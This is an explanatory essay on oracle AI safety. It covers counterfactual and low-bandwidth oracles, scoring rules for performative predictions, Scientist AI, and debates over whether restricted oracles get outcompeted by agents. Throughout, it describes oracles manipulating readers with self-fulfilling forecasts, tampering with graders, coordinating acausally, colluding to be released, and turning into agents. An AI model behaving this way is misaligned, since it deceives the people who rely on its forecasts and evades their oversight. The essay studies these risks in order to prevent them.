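cousin_it accepted a simpler precaution against the bucket chain. Whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for N days. The oracle then predicts a world in which nobody reads any oracle's answer during that time, so no message from beyond the N days can reach it. When there is no erasure, people can use oracles as often as they like. cousin_it called this a big improvement and suggested that insurance could cover the cost of the pauses.

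The time lost to waiting depends heavily on how people arrange the draws. At ε = 1%, an office that asks a 30-day oracle one question a day will have an erasure after about 100 days of use on average, so it will spend 23% of its time waiting. If it asks ten questions a day with a separate draw for each, it will spend about three-quarters of its time waiting. Using a single draw for all of a day's questions brings the waiting back down to 23%.

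The pause also has to cover everybody's oracles, since a rival's answers could carry the message just as well. cousin_it made a similar complaint about an earlier idea to use only short-range oracles and never let their ranges overlap. That would take worldwide coordination, and people would be tempted to break the rule to get more power. A pause that people would break does harm even if no erasure ever happens, because the oracle predicts what they would actually do after an erasure. If they would cheat, the answers they read today may already contain a message from further in the future.

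The pause also doesn't protect against a hostile AI that appears within the N days. If the chance of that is 1% a year, a message from a week ahead has about a one-in-5,000 chance of being hostile, and a three-month forecast has a one-in-400 chance. The researchers who read 99 batches of predicted posts would take that one-in-400 risk 99 times. If the risks are independent and any such AI would take the opportunity, the chance that at least one batch contains a hostile AI's work is 22%. The researchers would gain roughly 25 years of research in about two years, but they would also take on about 25 years' worth of this risk in that time.

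Hubinger's scheme can't be combined with the pause, because the person answering after an erasure has to consult the oracle. Dai's forum entry can be combined with it, since the researchers only have to write their posts without an oracle until the three months are over.

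## How much safety do the restrictions buy, and is there a cheaper way to get it?

Erasures, short lists and pauses are worth the lost usefulness only if they make an oracle safe. The counterfactual oracle's safety depends on four assumptions: the oracle optimizes only its reward in the current episode, it can't corrupt the grader, training produces a system that optimizes the reward its designers wrote, and no other oracle interferes while an answer is hidden. The low-bandwidth oracle relies on the first three, and its short list still limits the harm if one of them fails.

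### Caring about only one answer

An oracle that optimises each answer separately could look identical in training to one that optimises across all its answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes compare three oracles. One makes each prediction as accurate as it can, another maximises its total accuracy over every prediction it will ever make, and the third minimises its total inaccuracy over all of them. The three give the same answers in training if their predictions don't affect later questions. Once people act on the answers, the oracle that maximises total accuracy does better if it gets a rapid stream of easy questions, while the one that minimises total inaccuracy does better if people ask it hardly anything.

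Erasure doesn't remove an oracle's incentive to distort a forecast so that it gets easier questions later. Suppose the distortion adds 1 to the forecast's squared error, but people who read the forecast go on to ask easier questions, which cuts the error on each of the next 100 answers by 0.1. Only erased answers are scored, so at ε = 1% the distortion adds 0.01 to the oracle's expected error on the forecast and removes about 0.1 from its expected error on the later answers. Making erasure rarer shrinks both numbers by about the same factor, so the oracle still gains from the distortion.

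Armstrong replied that designers can write a reward that stops at the end of the episode. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that many training methods produce single-episode oracles by default. But they don't know how to make this outcome more likely, and current methods can't confirm that it has happened.

Even an oracle that cares only about its own episode might cooperate with its successors. It might reason that nearly identical copies will face similar questions and make the same choice it does. If each copy gives up a little accuracy to make the others' questions easier, they can all do better overall. Decision theorists call this acausal reasoning, because the copies' choices match without one causing another. The oracle can't gain this way in training, so it gives ordinary answers there, and good training results don't rule out the behaviour.

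### A grader that can't be fooled

People don't see the oracle's answer during an erasure, so they can't tell whether it has forecast a share price or attacked the machine that grades the forecast. One forum critic suggested that the highest-scoring output might be one that subtly alters the grader so that it always reports a match. The critic added that people couldn't catch this because the design keeps them from seeing the answer.

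The usual reply is to make the grader too simple to attack. It can record the ground truth before it opens the answer and then do a single subtraction. If it accepts only a fixed-length number, an attacker has very few ways to exploit it. This is convincing for share prices but not for the forum posts in Dai's contest entry, where the grader is a machine-learning model that has to read long texts. A trustworthy grader is harder to build for more ambitious questions.

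With a low-bandwidth oracle, the graders are often people. If they know which research team the oracle named, they may judge that team more kindly, so a careful funder would not tell them which team it was.

### Incentives or selection?

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume a system that already finds the highest-scoring output, and they design the reward so that this output is harmless. Other researchers think it is more useful to ask which systems training is likely to produce.

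Forum commenters have disagreed about how dangerous self-fulfilling predictions are. One argued that developers only need to be careful about credit assignment, meaning which results they use to adjust the model. If nobody reads a prediction before its outcome is settled, training never rewards the model for influencing its readers. Another replied that a superintelligent model could work out that self-fulfilling predictions exist even if it had never seen one in training. A third found that far-fetched and was more worried about agents.

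Rubi and Johannes give an example in which an event has an 80% chance of happening if the oracle announces 80%, and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because the expected squared error is 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that only reports its estimates does not favour either announcement. Both oracles do equally well on historical data. There is some reason to expect the second kind, because both must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also do a further calculation that never changes its answer in training.

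Simplicity may not be enough to prevent manipulation, though. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could start manipulating outcomes even if its developers never train it on the effects of its predictions. It might learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might behave differently once it notices that it can influence events. Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment. Finally, competition could favour manipulative models. For example, a firm that tries ten forecasting models and keeps the one with the best record in use may keep the one whose forecasts most influenced events.

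Erasure guards against that kind of competition only if developers also compare models on erased runs alone. Even then, a counterfactual oracle may understand that people usually read its answers, while predicting a world in which they don't. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The question is about fiction, but she may still pick the answer that impresses her friends. Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't realise it can affect anything, but removing that knowledge reliably is hard and might make its answers worse.

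The incentive argument shows that a counterfactual oracle has nothing to gain from manipulation if it pursues the stated reward, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce an oracle that pursues that reward.

### When other oracles interfere

A shared random draw protects oracles from each other, but only if all their owners use it. Rubi and Johannes considered asking each oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. With several oracles, each prediction then depends on the others' predictions. For the company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's market that makes 6 when nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p when people read a forecast of p, one oracle would predict 6. Two would each predict 7.8, and five would each predict 9.9, which is close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

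The suggested remedy is to have the oracle predict what would happen if people read a simple forecaster's prediction instead of the oracle's. If the simple forecast is 5, the oracle predicts 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. Developers could train for this by showing readers the simple forecast in a random 1% of runs, so nobody would go without a forecast. Rival firms would still have to switch to the simple forecast at the same moments, and the oracle must not influence which simple forecaster they use.

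### Harm without a motive

If all four assumptions hold, a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its answers can still do harm. It may accurately predict a message that a hostile system would write, or tell a criminal which phishing email will work.

The low-bandwidth oracle has the opposite strengths. People remove dangerous entries from its list, but the oracle still has an incentive to pick a self-fulfilling answer from those that remain. A counterfactual oracle that answered from a short list would have both protections, but both restrictions would make it less useful.

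### What the alternatives assume

Other proposals avoid some of these costs by relying on different assumptions.

| Approach | What people can do without | What they assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Train on records older than the model | Erasures and long waits for grades | The model behaves the same way once people read its forecasts |
| Change the scoring rule | Erasures | The forecast has limited influence on a question with only two outcomes |
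| Make two forecasters compete | Erasures and forecasts of an unread world | The forecasters don't collude, and people can list their options |
| Answer with a range | Forecasts of an unread world | The oracle can tell how people would react to any range |
| Train a predictor with no stake in outcomes | Erasures, short lists and grading in use | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them |

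### Training on old records

Training on questions that are already settled requires no erasures or waiting. If developers stop training before people start using the model, the model also cannot gain further reward from a release message.

But old records reflect the decisions people made at the time, and people may decide differently once they have the model's forecasts. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low-risk because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they would have sent these patients home.

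Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% die without it. A model trained on records of patients who received intensive care predicts that 5% will die. If doctors see that low risk and withhold intensive care, 15% die, even though nobody was manipulated and the forecast was accurate for the patients in the records.

Erasure would lead to the same mistake here. When the forecast is hidden, doctors treat asthma patients as they always have, so the grader marks the 5% forecast as correct. The doctors need two forecasts, one for if they admit the patient and one for if they send the patient home. Zezulka and Genin recommend making a prediction like this for each possible decision.

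A second example is about job training. Swiss records show that employment offices were less likely to give the best courses to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, although those people would have benefited most. A forecast based on these records could persuade officials that such people can't be helped. They would then withhold the courses again, and the forecast would come true.

Predicting the result of each decision is harder than predicting what usually happens. If doctors have hardly ever sent an asthma patient home, the records contain little evidence about what would happen if they did.

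### Changing the scoring rule

Developers might instead look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when people read every answer. Ordinary proper scoring rules don't do this when the forecast can affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes it can't, and that a 1956 paper had already stated this assumption explicitly.

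Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They count a forecast as honest if it is still correct after people have heard it. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest.

For example, suppose that announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.49 + 0.3p. The only honest forecast is 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the oracle announces 85%, the true probability rises to 74.5%, so the forecast is off by more than ten percentage points, but its expected squared error falls to 0.201. The error falls because the higher forecast makes the event more predictable, which outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

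When a question has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as people like. But any such rule has to penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert paid under it might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only at the probabilities where mistakes are penalized heavily.

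With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues ran a simulation with five outcomes and readers who reacted in random ways. In the 948 cases that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.100 from the truth, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Since the reactions were random, this isn't an estimate of the error in a real market.

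Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation on questions with two outcomes. Chan constructed a simple class of rules for such questions that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

Developers can also get honest forecasts by changing the training. The developer adjusts the forecast to fit the latest outcome, as if the forecast hadn't affected it, then publishes the new forecast and repeats. In the company example, the forecasts would go from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and eventually settle at 10.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods like this lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. Because the oracle never compares one self-confirming answer with another, it has no goal that could guide the choice. However, the choice depends on accidents such as where training started, so the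 founder in Heitzig's example could get 10% or 90%.

These methods deal with an oracle that manipulates people to improve its accuracy, but not with Armstrong and O'Rorke's release message. People read the answer before the grade arrives, so an oracle that got out in the meantime could seize control of its own score. Erasure rules this out because the oracle always scores zero when people read its answer.

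### Two forecasters in competition

If an oracle predicts the result of each option, people can choose the option they like best. But this gives the oracle an incentive to misreport the results of some options so that people choose a different one.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier research. One option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the oracle is honest, people choose the first option, and the oracle's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, people choose the second, which is easier to predict, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56. The earlier research proved that no scoring rule of the usual kind prevents this for a single forecaster when people always choose the option that looks best.

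Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the other. If they disagree about an option, people believe the more favourable forecast. Suppose both falsely claim that the first option has a 20% chance. People choose the second, and both forecasters score zero. If one of them switches to the truth, people choose the first option, and the honest forecaster scores 0.22 while the other scores −0.22. Neither gains by steering people towards a predictable option, because that helps both equally and the benefits cancel out.

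Hudson's rule scores only the forecasts for the option people choose, so they never have to carry out a bad option just to grade a forecast, unlike the committee in Dai's contest entry. They can also pick at random among the options they find acceptable, which gives the forecasters a reason to be honest about all of those options.

The options need to be detailed, because forecasters can influence choices that are left unspecified. Hudson imagines a professor who asks which restaurant to go to for lunch but doesn't say what she will order. The forecasters could, for example, predict that she won't enjoy her meal, which would lead her to order something cheap. More detail means more options, but a search that halves the list each time can find the best of a million in 20 comparisons.

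Hudson tested competitive scoring in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker relied on the models' forecasts to choose actions, and the training let the models learn from their influence on its choices. Models with no safeguard became very accurate about the chosen action because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

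Hudson also tried to train manipulation out of models that had already learned it. Training that ignored the forecast's influence, as training on historical data does, reduced it. Competition between two different forecasts from the same model reduced manipulation faster and further, and left the decision-maker better off.

The theory assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work. Collusion is a bigger worry if the forecasters have any goal besides their scores. Two copies that shared the goal of getting out could send the same message, meant to get them released. They would tie and score zero, as they would if both answered honestly.

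### Answering with a range

Heitzig's proposal lets the oracle influence its readers but does not let it choose between self-confirming answers. The oracle reports a set of values instead of a single value. The set must contain exactly the results that could follow if readers acted on the whole set, on any part of it, or on no answer. Several sets may qualify, so the oracle has to report the smallest. If reading the answer makes no difference to the outcome, the smallest set is the ordinary forecast.

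The simplest version allows only unbroken ranges. Under mild conditions, one end of the range is what would happen without an answer, and the other is the self-confirming value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the company above, the range runs from 6, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 10.5, the self-confirming value.

The range can also be misleadingly gloomy or too wide to use. Heitzig works through the startup example, assuming a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a chance that starts at 40% drifts down towards 10%. A second version includes every self-confirming answer and runs from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. People have to decide in advance which version to use.

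The rule also needs an estimate of how readers would react to every possible set, although they see only one. Heitzig leaves open how to get good estimates for the sets they don't see. The estimates would come from a trained network, so people still have to trust that training hasn't led the network to distort them.

### A predictor with no stake in outcomes

The most ambitious alternative is Scientist AI, a design led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design is meant to be highly intelligent, with as little as possible of the other two.

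Scientist AI is built around a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The developers first sort its training data into facts and claims. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, facts include direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of running code. Everything else is entered as a record of who claimed what. For example, a forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 is entered as the fact that a particular source made it, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the forecast is to be right. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from people's writing without copying their goals.

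The other main rule is that training may not depend on what happens after people use the predictions. Developers can't reward the Predictor for good results or choose between versions of it by how well they perform in use. Because it trains on a fixed collection of data, nobody has to erase its answers or keep them short. People can also ask it questions whose answers nobody can ever grade, which neither of Armstrong's designs allows.

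The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested limiting the system to counterfactual questions as one possible precaution. The 2026 version lets the Predictor account for what will happen once people have read its answer. If several answers would come true, separate software chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can inspect. Heitzig offers the smallest-set rule as one candidate.

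Bengio and colleagues approach safety as a question about selection. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, and prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with about the same training error, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such Predictors up to 1,000 times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

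The strength of the guarantee depends on the real values of those two numbers, which are only illustrative here. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the Predictor to make many coordinated errors, always understating the danger. They expect C to be small because training never rewards those errors. A sceptic can accept the proof and still doubt that C is small. Training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident, for example if the skills needed to predict scheming agents also made a Predictor more likely to scheme. Bengio and colleagues include such accidental links in C, but nobody yet knows how large their effect is.

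The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing accurate answers. It applies to one Predictor at a time, and Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between Predictors to future work, so other oracles remain a problem here too.

### Using the Predictor to check an agent

A Predictor could also make an agent safer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and other controls verify the proposal independently.

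In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the system compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 1 in 1,000 with it. The patch multiplies the odds of harm by about ten, so the system blocks it if the owners allow at most a doubling. Heitzig suggests using a range of estimates here as well, so that the system could act on the worst one or refer an unclear case to a person.

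For this check, the Predictor gives only one probability for each proposed action, and a program compares it with a limit, so the Predictor has almost no room to persuade anyone. But it has to understand the agent's plan well enough to detect any danger, because the agent goes ahead if the Predictor misses it.

The project is still at an early stage. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation behind it, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and the system was still under construction in November 2026. The 2026 safety paper sets requirements for sorting facts from claims but doesn't provide a finished method. As an early test, it suggests training an existing language model further on sorted data and checking whether the model becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

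## Why did early critics expect restricted oracles to be outcompeted, and what were the replies?

A safe oracle protects people only while they use it instead of something more dangerous. The competitiveness objection is the argument that they won't. Critics first made it against ordinary oracles, years before Armstrong's two designs, and it has four premises:

1. An oracle is less useful than an agent of similar intelligence.
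2. Its owner can easily turn it into an agent.
3. Many people and organisations have reasons to do so, or to build an agent from scratch.
4. One of them is enough to undo the safety that everyone else's caution has bought.

The argument grew out of a debate about "tool AI". In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, why a computer that could work out the results of different actions couldn't simply report them. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the exchange for publication. The following year Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the idea. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his text, which uses Google Maps as its main example of a tool. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver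 decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which he thought other writers imagined as hostile systems trapped in a box, but critics raised much the same objection to both.

### Is an agent more useful?

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to arrive as a tool, because practically all existing software can run as one. Critics replied in 2012 that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software seems to work by making suggestions only because people notice the programs they interact with. Elsewhere, consulting a person usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

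The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one step of a process gets faster, further speedups to it help less because the other steps take up most of the time. If a person's check takes half the time of a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed.

The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the machine and five for the person. Removing the person doubles the speed. Once the machine is ten times faster, the decision takes five and a half minutes with the person and half a minute without, so removing the person makes it 11 times faster.

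"Advanced chess", where people play with computer help, went this way. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked from the machine's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 players increasingly won because a human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a person who oversees a medical decision may catch kinds of errors that can't occur in chess.

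Gwern's less familiar argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can pick which examples to learn from, decide how long to work on a problem, and run an experiment to fill a gap in its data. Choosing its own data can greatly reduce how much it needs. For example, a system might have to find the melting point of a new alloy, to the nearest degree, in a range of 1,000 degrees, when each test shows only whether a sample melted. It can finish in ten tests if it chooses temperatures that halve the range each time, but it will need a thousand or more if the temperatures come at random. Gwern cites theoretical results showing similar reductions for toy problems, and gives the Go program AlphaGo as a practical case. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from records of human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

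Gwern also describes a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof covers only performance, not how much damage each kind of system does when it goes wrong.

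Several of the advantages on Gwern's list don't require an agent in the sense that worries safety researchers. Designers can let an oracle choose which part of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute, and its only action in the world will still be an answer. Karnofsky suggested that a tool could specify what data it needed and people could fetch it, or they could allow the tool a small fixed set of safe queries. So the intelligence argument is strongest where a system has to learn from many quick experiments in the outside world.

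### How the restrictions widen the gap

These critics were thinking of an ordinary oracle that can answer at any length and as often as people like. Armstrong's restrictions make the first premise harder to deny.

Because erasures must be random, a counterfactual oracle can't direct them towards the questions that would teach it most. In the alloy example, an agent needs ten tests. If people instead asked a counterfactual oracle the ten most informative questions, repeating each one until an erasure allowed the grader to score it, they would have to ask about 1,000 questions at an erasure probability of 1%. If they asked about temperatures at random, they would need 100,000 or more. Training the oracle on old records first would avoid much of this questioning, but a new alloy has no old records.

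A low-bandwidth oracle can learn from every answer, but Amdahl's law severely limits how much a faster oracle would speed up the work. When people build a long answer from short ones, they have to grade each piece before asking for the next, and a faster machine doesn't shorten the wait for the ground truth. If a job has 50 steps, each depending on the one before, and every grade takes a week, the oracle would need almost a year, even if it ran a thousand times faster. An agent might finish the same job in an afternoon.

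A counterfactual oracle could give all 50 answers without delay if none were erased. At ε = 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one is erased, and the asker then has to stop because she isn't allowed to ask again. The gap nearly disappears for proofs, which a computer can grade at once.

### Do tools and agents compete at all?

One computer scientist, asked about Gwern's essay, agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, but thought that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In this view, the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data, and developers can then add a light layer that makes the model act. The computer scientist estimated that 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, went into the predictor.

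Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that a collection of AI services could provide general intelligence without a single agent in charge. In Gwern's summary, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but expects narrow tools to win economically anyway. More recently, Keep The Future Human, a website that campaigns against building uncontrollable AI, has argued that tool AI can deliver almost everything people want without any loss of national security.

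Specialisation is a good answer to the claim that agents must be more intelligent. If most of the intelligence comes from prediction, an oracle needn't be much less intelligent than an agent. But the same numbers make the second premise more plausible, because whoever owns the predictor could turn it into an agent by adding the last 0.1% of the computing.

### Turning an oracle into an agent

Tallinn thought that turning an oracle into an agent would take only a trivial "master" program, which asks the oracle a question, carries out the answer and repeats. He imagined one that kept asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that an oracle that could answer this would be enormously dangerous, although he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. He compared the master program to connecting Google Maps to a car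 so that it could drive itself, which he said a reasonable person would find neither easy nor tempting. Technology companies have since worked hard to develop cars that drive themselves in roughly this way.

An oracle might also encourage people to turn it into an agent. In the forum post *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong points out that anyone who asks an AI for a plan already has an exceptionally powerful resource in the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. The conversion could be a side effect of something complicated, or people could consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that it would in effect be acting through them.

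A commenter objected that a tool told to do one limited task and then stop would be disobeying if it created an agent to carry on. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't prevent it from suggesting a plan that would turn it into an agent. The exchange ended without agreement, with the remark that Google Maps doesn't send people somewhere they didn't ask to go.

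Both of Armstrong's restricted designs block this route. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for a plan that people read, and a low-bandwidth oracle can name only the plans on its list. But these restrictions are largely rules about how people run the machine, and its owner can stop following them, for example by lengthening the list or skipping the weekly grade. Even a short list is enough to make an agent, because a master program can offer the oracle 32 possible actions, carry out the one it names, and immediately offer 32 more.

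A counterfactual oracle would make a worse agent at first, because it forecasts a world in which nobody acts on its answers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's invented market, profits were 30% higher than such an oracle predicted. Its owner could correct this by retraining it on answers that people had read, which would restore its incentive to manipulate readers.

The second premise therefore mostly holds. Sotala and Yampolskiy also judged that owners could convert any oracle fairly easily and that many people would have a reason to, so they didn't regard oracles alone as a solution.

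### Who would want to?

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that oracles were "likely to be released" by their owners. Their examples include weapons and high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. They report that the US military wanted to move from having a person "in the loop", who must order each attack, to having one "on the loop", who supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Some missile defences already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If one side in a conflict hands control to faster machines, the other may have little choice but to do the same.

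Even without competition from rivals, a person close to death or a government losing a war might free a dangerous AI for a small chance of rescue. Someone who otherwise faces near-certain death gains from a 5% chance of survival, and a selfish owner won't count the risk to everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that some designers might free an AI because they believe advanced minds should have more freedom.

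People can also hand over control without deciding to. For example, doctors who come to trust a computer system that gives medical advice, such as APACHE, may follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended the Singularity Institute's position against Karnofsky and noted that an oracle might choose a plan beyond human understanding. A low-bandwidth oracle's advice is even harder to check, because the oracle names an entry on a list and can't give its reasons.

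The trading and weapons examples both involve high stakes, an opponent and very little time. A funder choosing between safety projects has no opponent and can take a month to decide, so she would gain almost nothing by letting the oracle send the money itself. The third premise is therefore strong for trading and war but much weaker for research. Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of hacking might slow the spread of agents, but expected the pressure to persist.

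In 2012, Karnofsky replied to the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone who releases an untested agent to gain power is ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of how to make agents safe, especially since it would slow the project down. He thought the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

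This reply doesn't refute the third premise, but it shows that the problem isn't unique to oracles. Any precaution that takes time, including the patient design of a safe agent, puts a careful developer behind a reckless one. Oracles are at a special disadvantage only if their restrictions set a developer back more than other precautions do.

### Is one agent enough?

Even a forum commenter who expected strict containment to work in most cases pointed out that everybody would have to use it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Karnofsky's suggestion that the first team with a tool-like oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a rival system, so the team wouldn't need other developers to agree to anything.

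The plan requires a lead long enough for the oracle to help, and Armstrong's restrictions slow the oracle down. If the nearest rival is six months behind and the team gets one 5-bit answer a week, it will have 26 answers, or 130 bits of advice, before the rival catches up. A counterfactual oracle could supply much more, but its forecasts describe a world in which nobody has read them, and a team that used them to take control would make the real world very different from that one. Tallinn doubted that taking control would be simple even with an unrestricted oracle, since a bug or an ambiguous question could cause a disaster along the way. The plan also protects the world by putting one team in charge of it, which many people would consider dangerous in itself.

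Other AI systems might also be able to stop a single dangerous agent. Sotala and Yampolskiy review proposals for a community of AIs that police one another, and think such a community might catch a member that went wrong. But the AIs doing the policing would have to be agents with safe goals, so people would first need to solve the problem that oracles were supposed to let them avoid.

A more modest reply is that even if all four premises are true, an oracle built to help with safety research doesn't have to win a market. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's proposal to build highly constrained systems first and use them to work out how to verify more intelligent ones. If a restricted oracle found a fatal flaw in a plan for a safe agent, it would have been worth building even if every company later bought agents. Karnofsky thought a tool might help so much with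 the theory of safe AI that it would make all the earlier work obsolete.

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected owners to release their oracles, but still listed oracles among the most promising approaches for the medium term. In their 2012 review, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also thought oracles were worth studying because they might be safer than unrestricted AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite that review for the point that confinement is much more reliable when designers plan for it from the start, which is a reason to work on confinement before there is an AI to confine.

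If a restricted oracle is meant as a stepping stone, the research done with it has to produce results before somebody releases a dangerous agent. The value of that research therefore depends on how hard competition pushes developers to hurry.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that pressure three years before Armstrong drafted his oracle designs. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

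A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

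In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount δ, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains δse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by δ. That costs δ/n.

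Teams keep cutting corners until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

s = μ / (en)

if μ is less than en. If μ is en or more, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, complete enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Suppose one team instead insists on complete safety, perhaps by using only restricted oracles, while the others stay at 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but their assumptions imply that the cautious team's chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. In this model, the fourth premise is very nearly right.

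The chance of disaster rises when the teams know about capabilities. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2, gives that chance according to whose capabilities they know.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the "nobody's" column, teams still choose complete safety when there are only two of them. Five teams would also choose it if their enmity were 0.4 or less. If complete safety slowed a team down only half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling μ to 4. Five bitter rivals would then choose s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster would drop from 60% to 20%. So whether rivals will accept a restricted oracle depends partly on how much usefulness they lose by using one. That loss is small for a team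 that wants proofs and large for a team with a 50-step job.

### When rivals hold back

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

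The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, in which tied firms advance no faster than safety research. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

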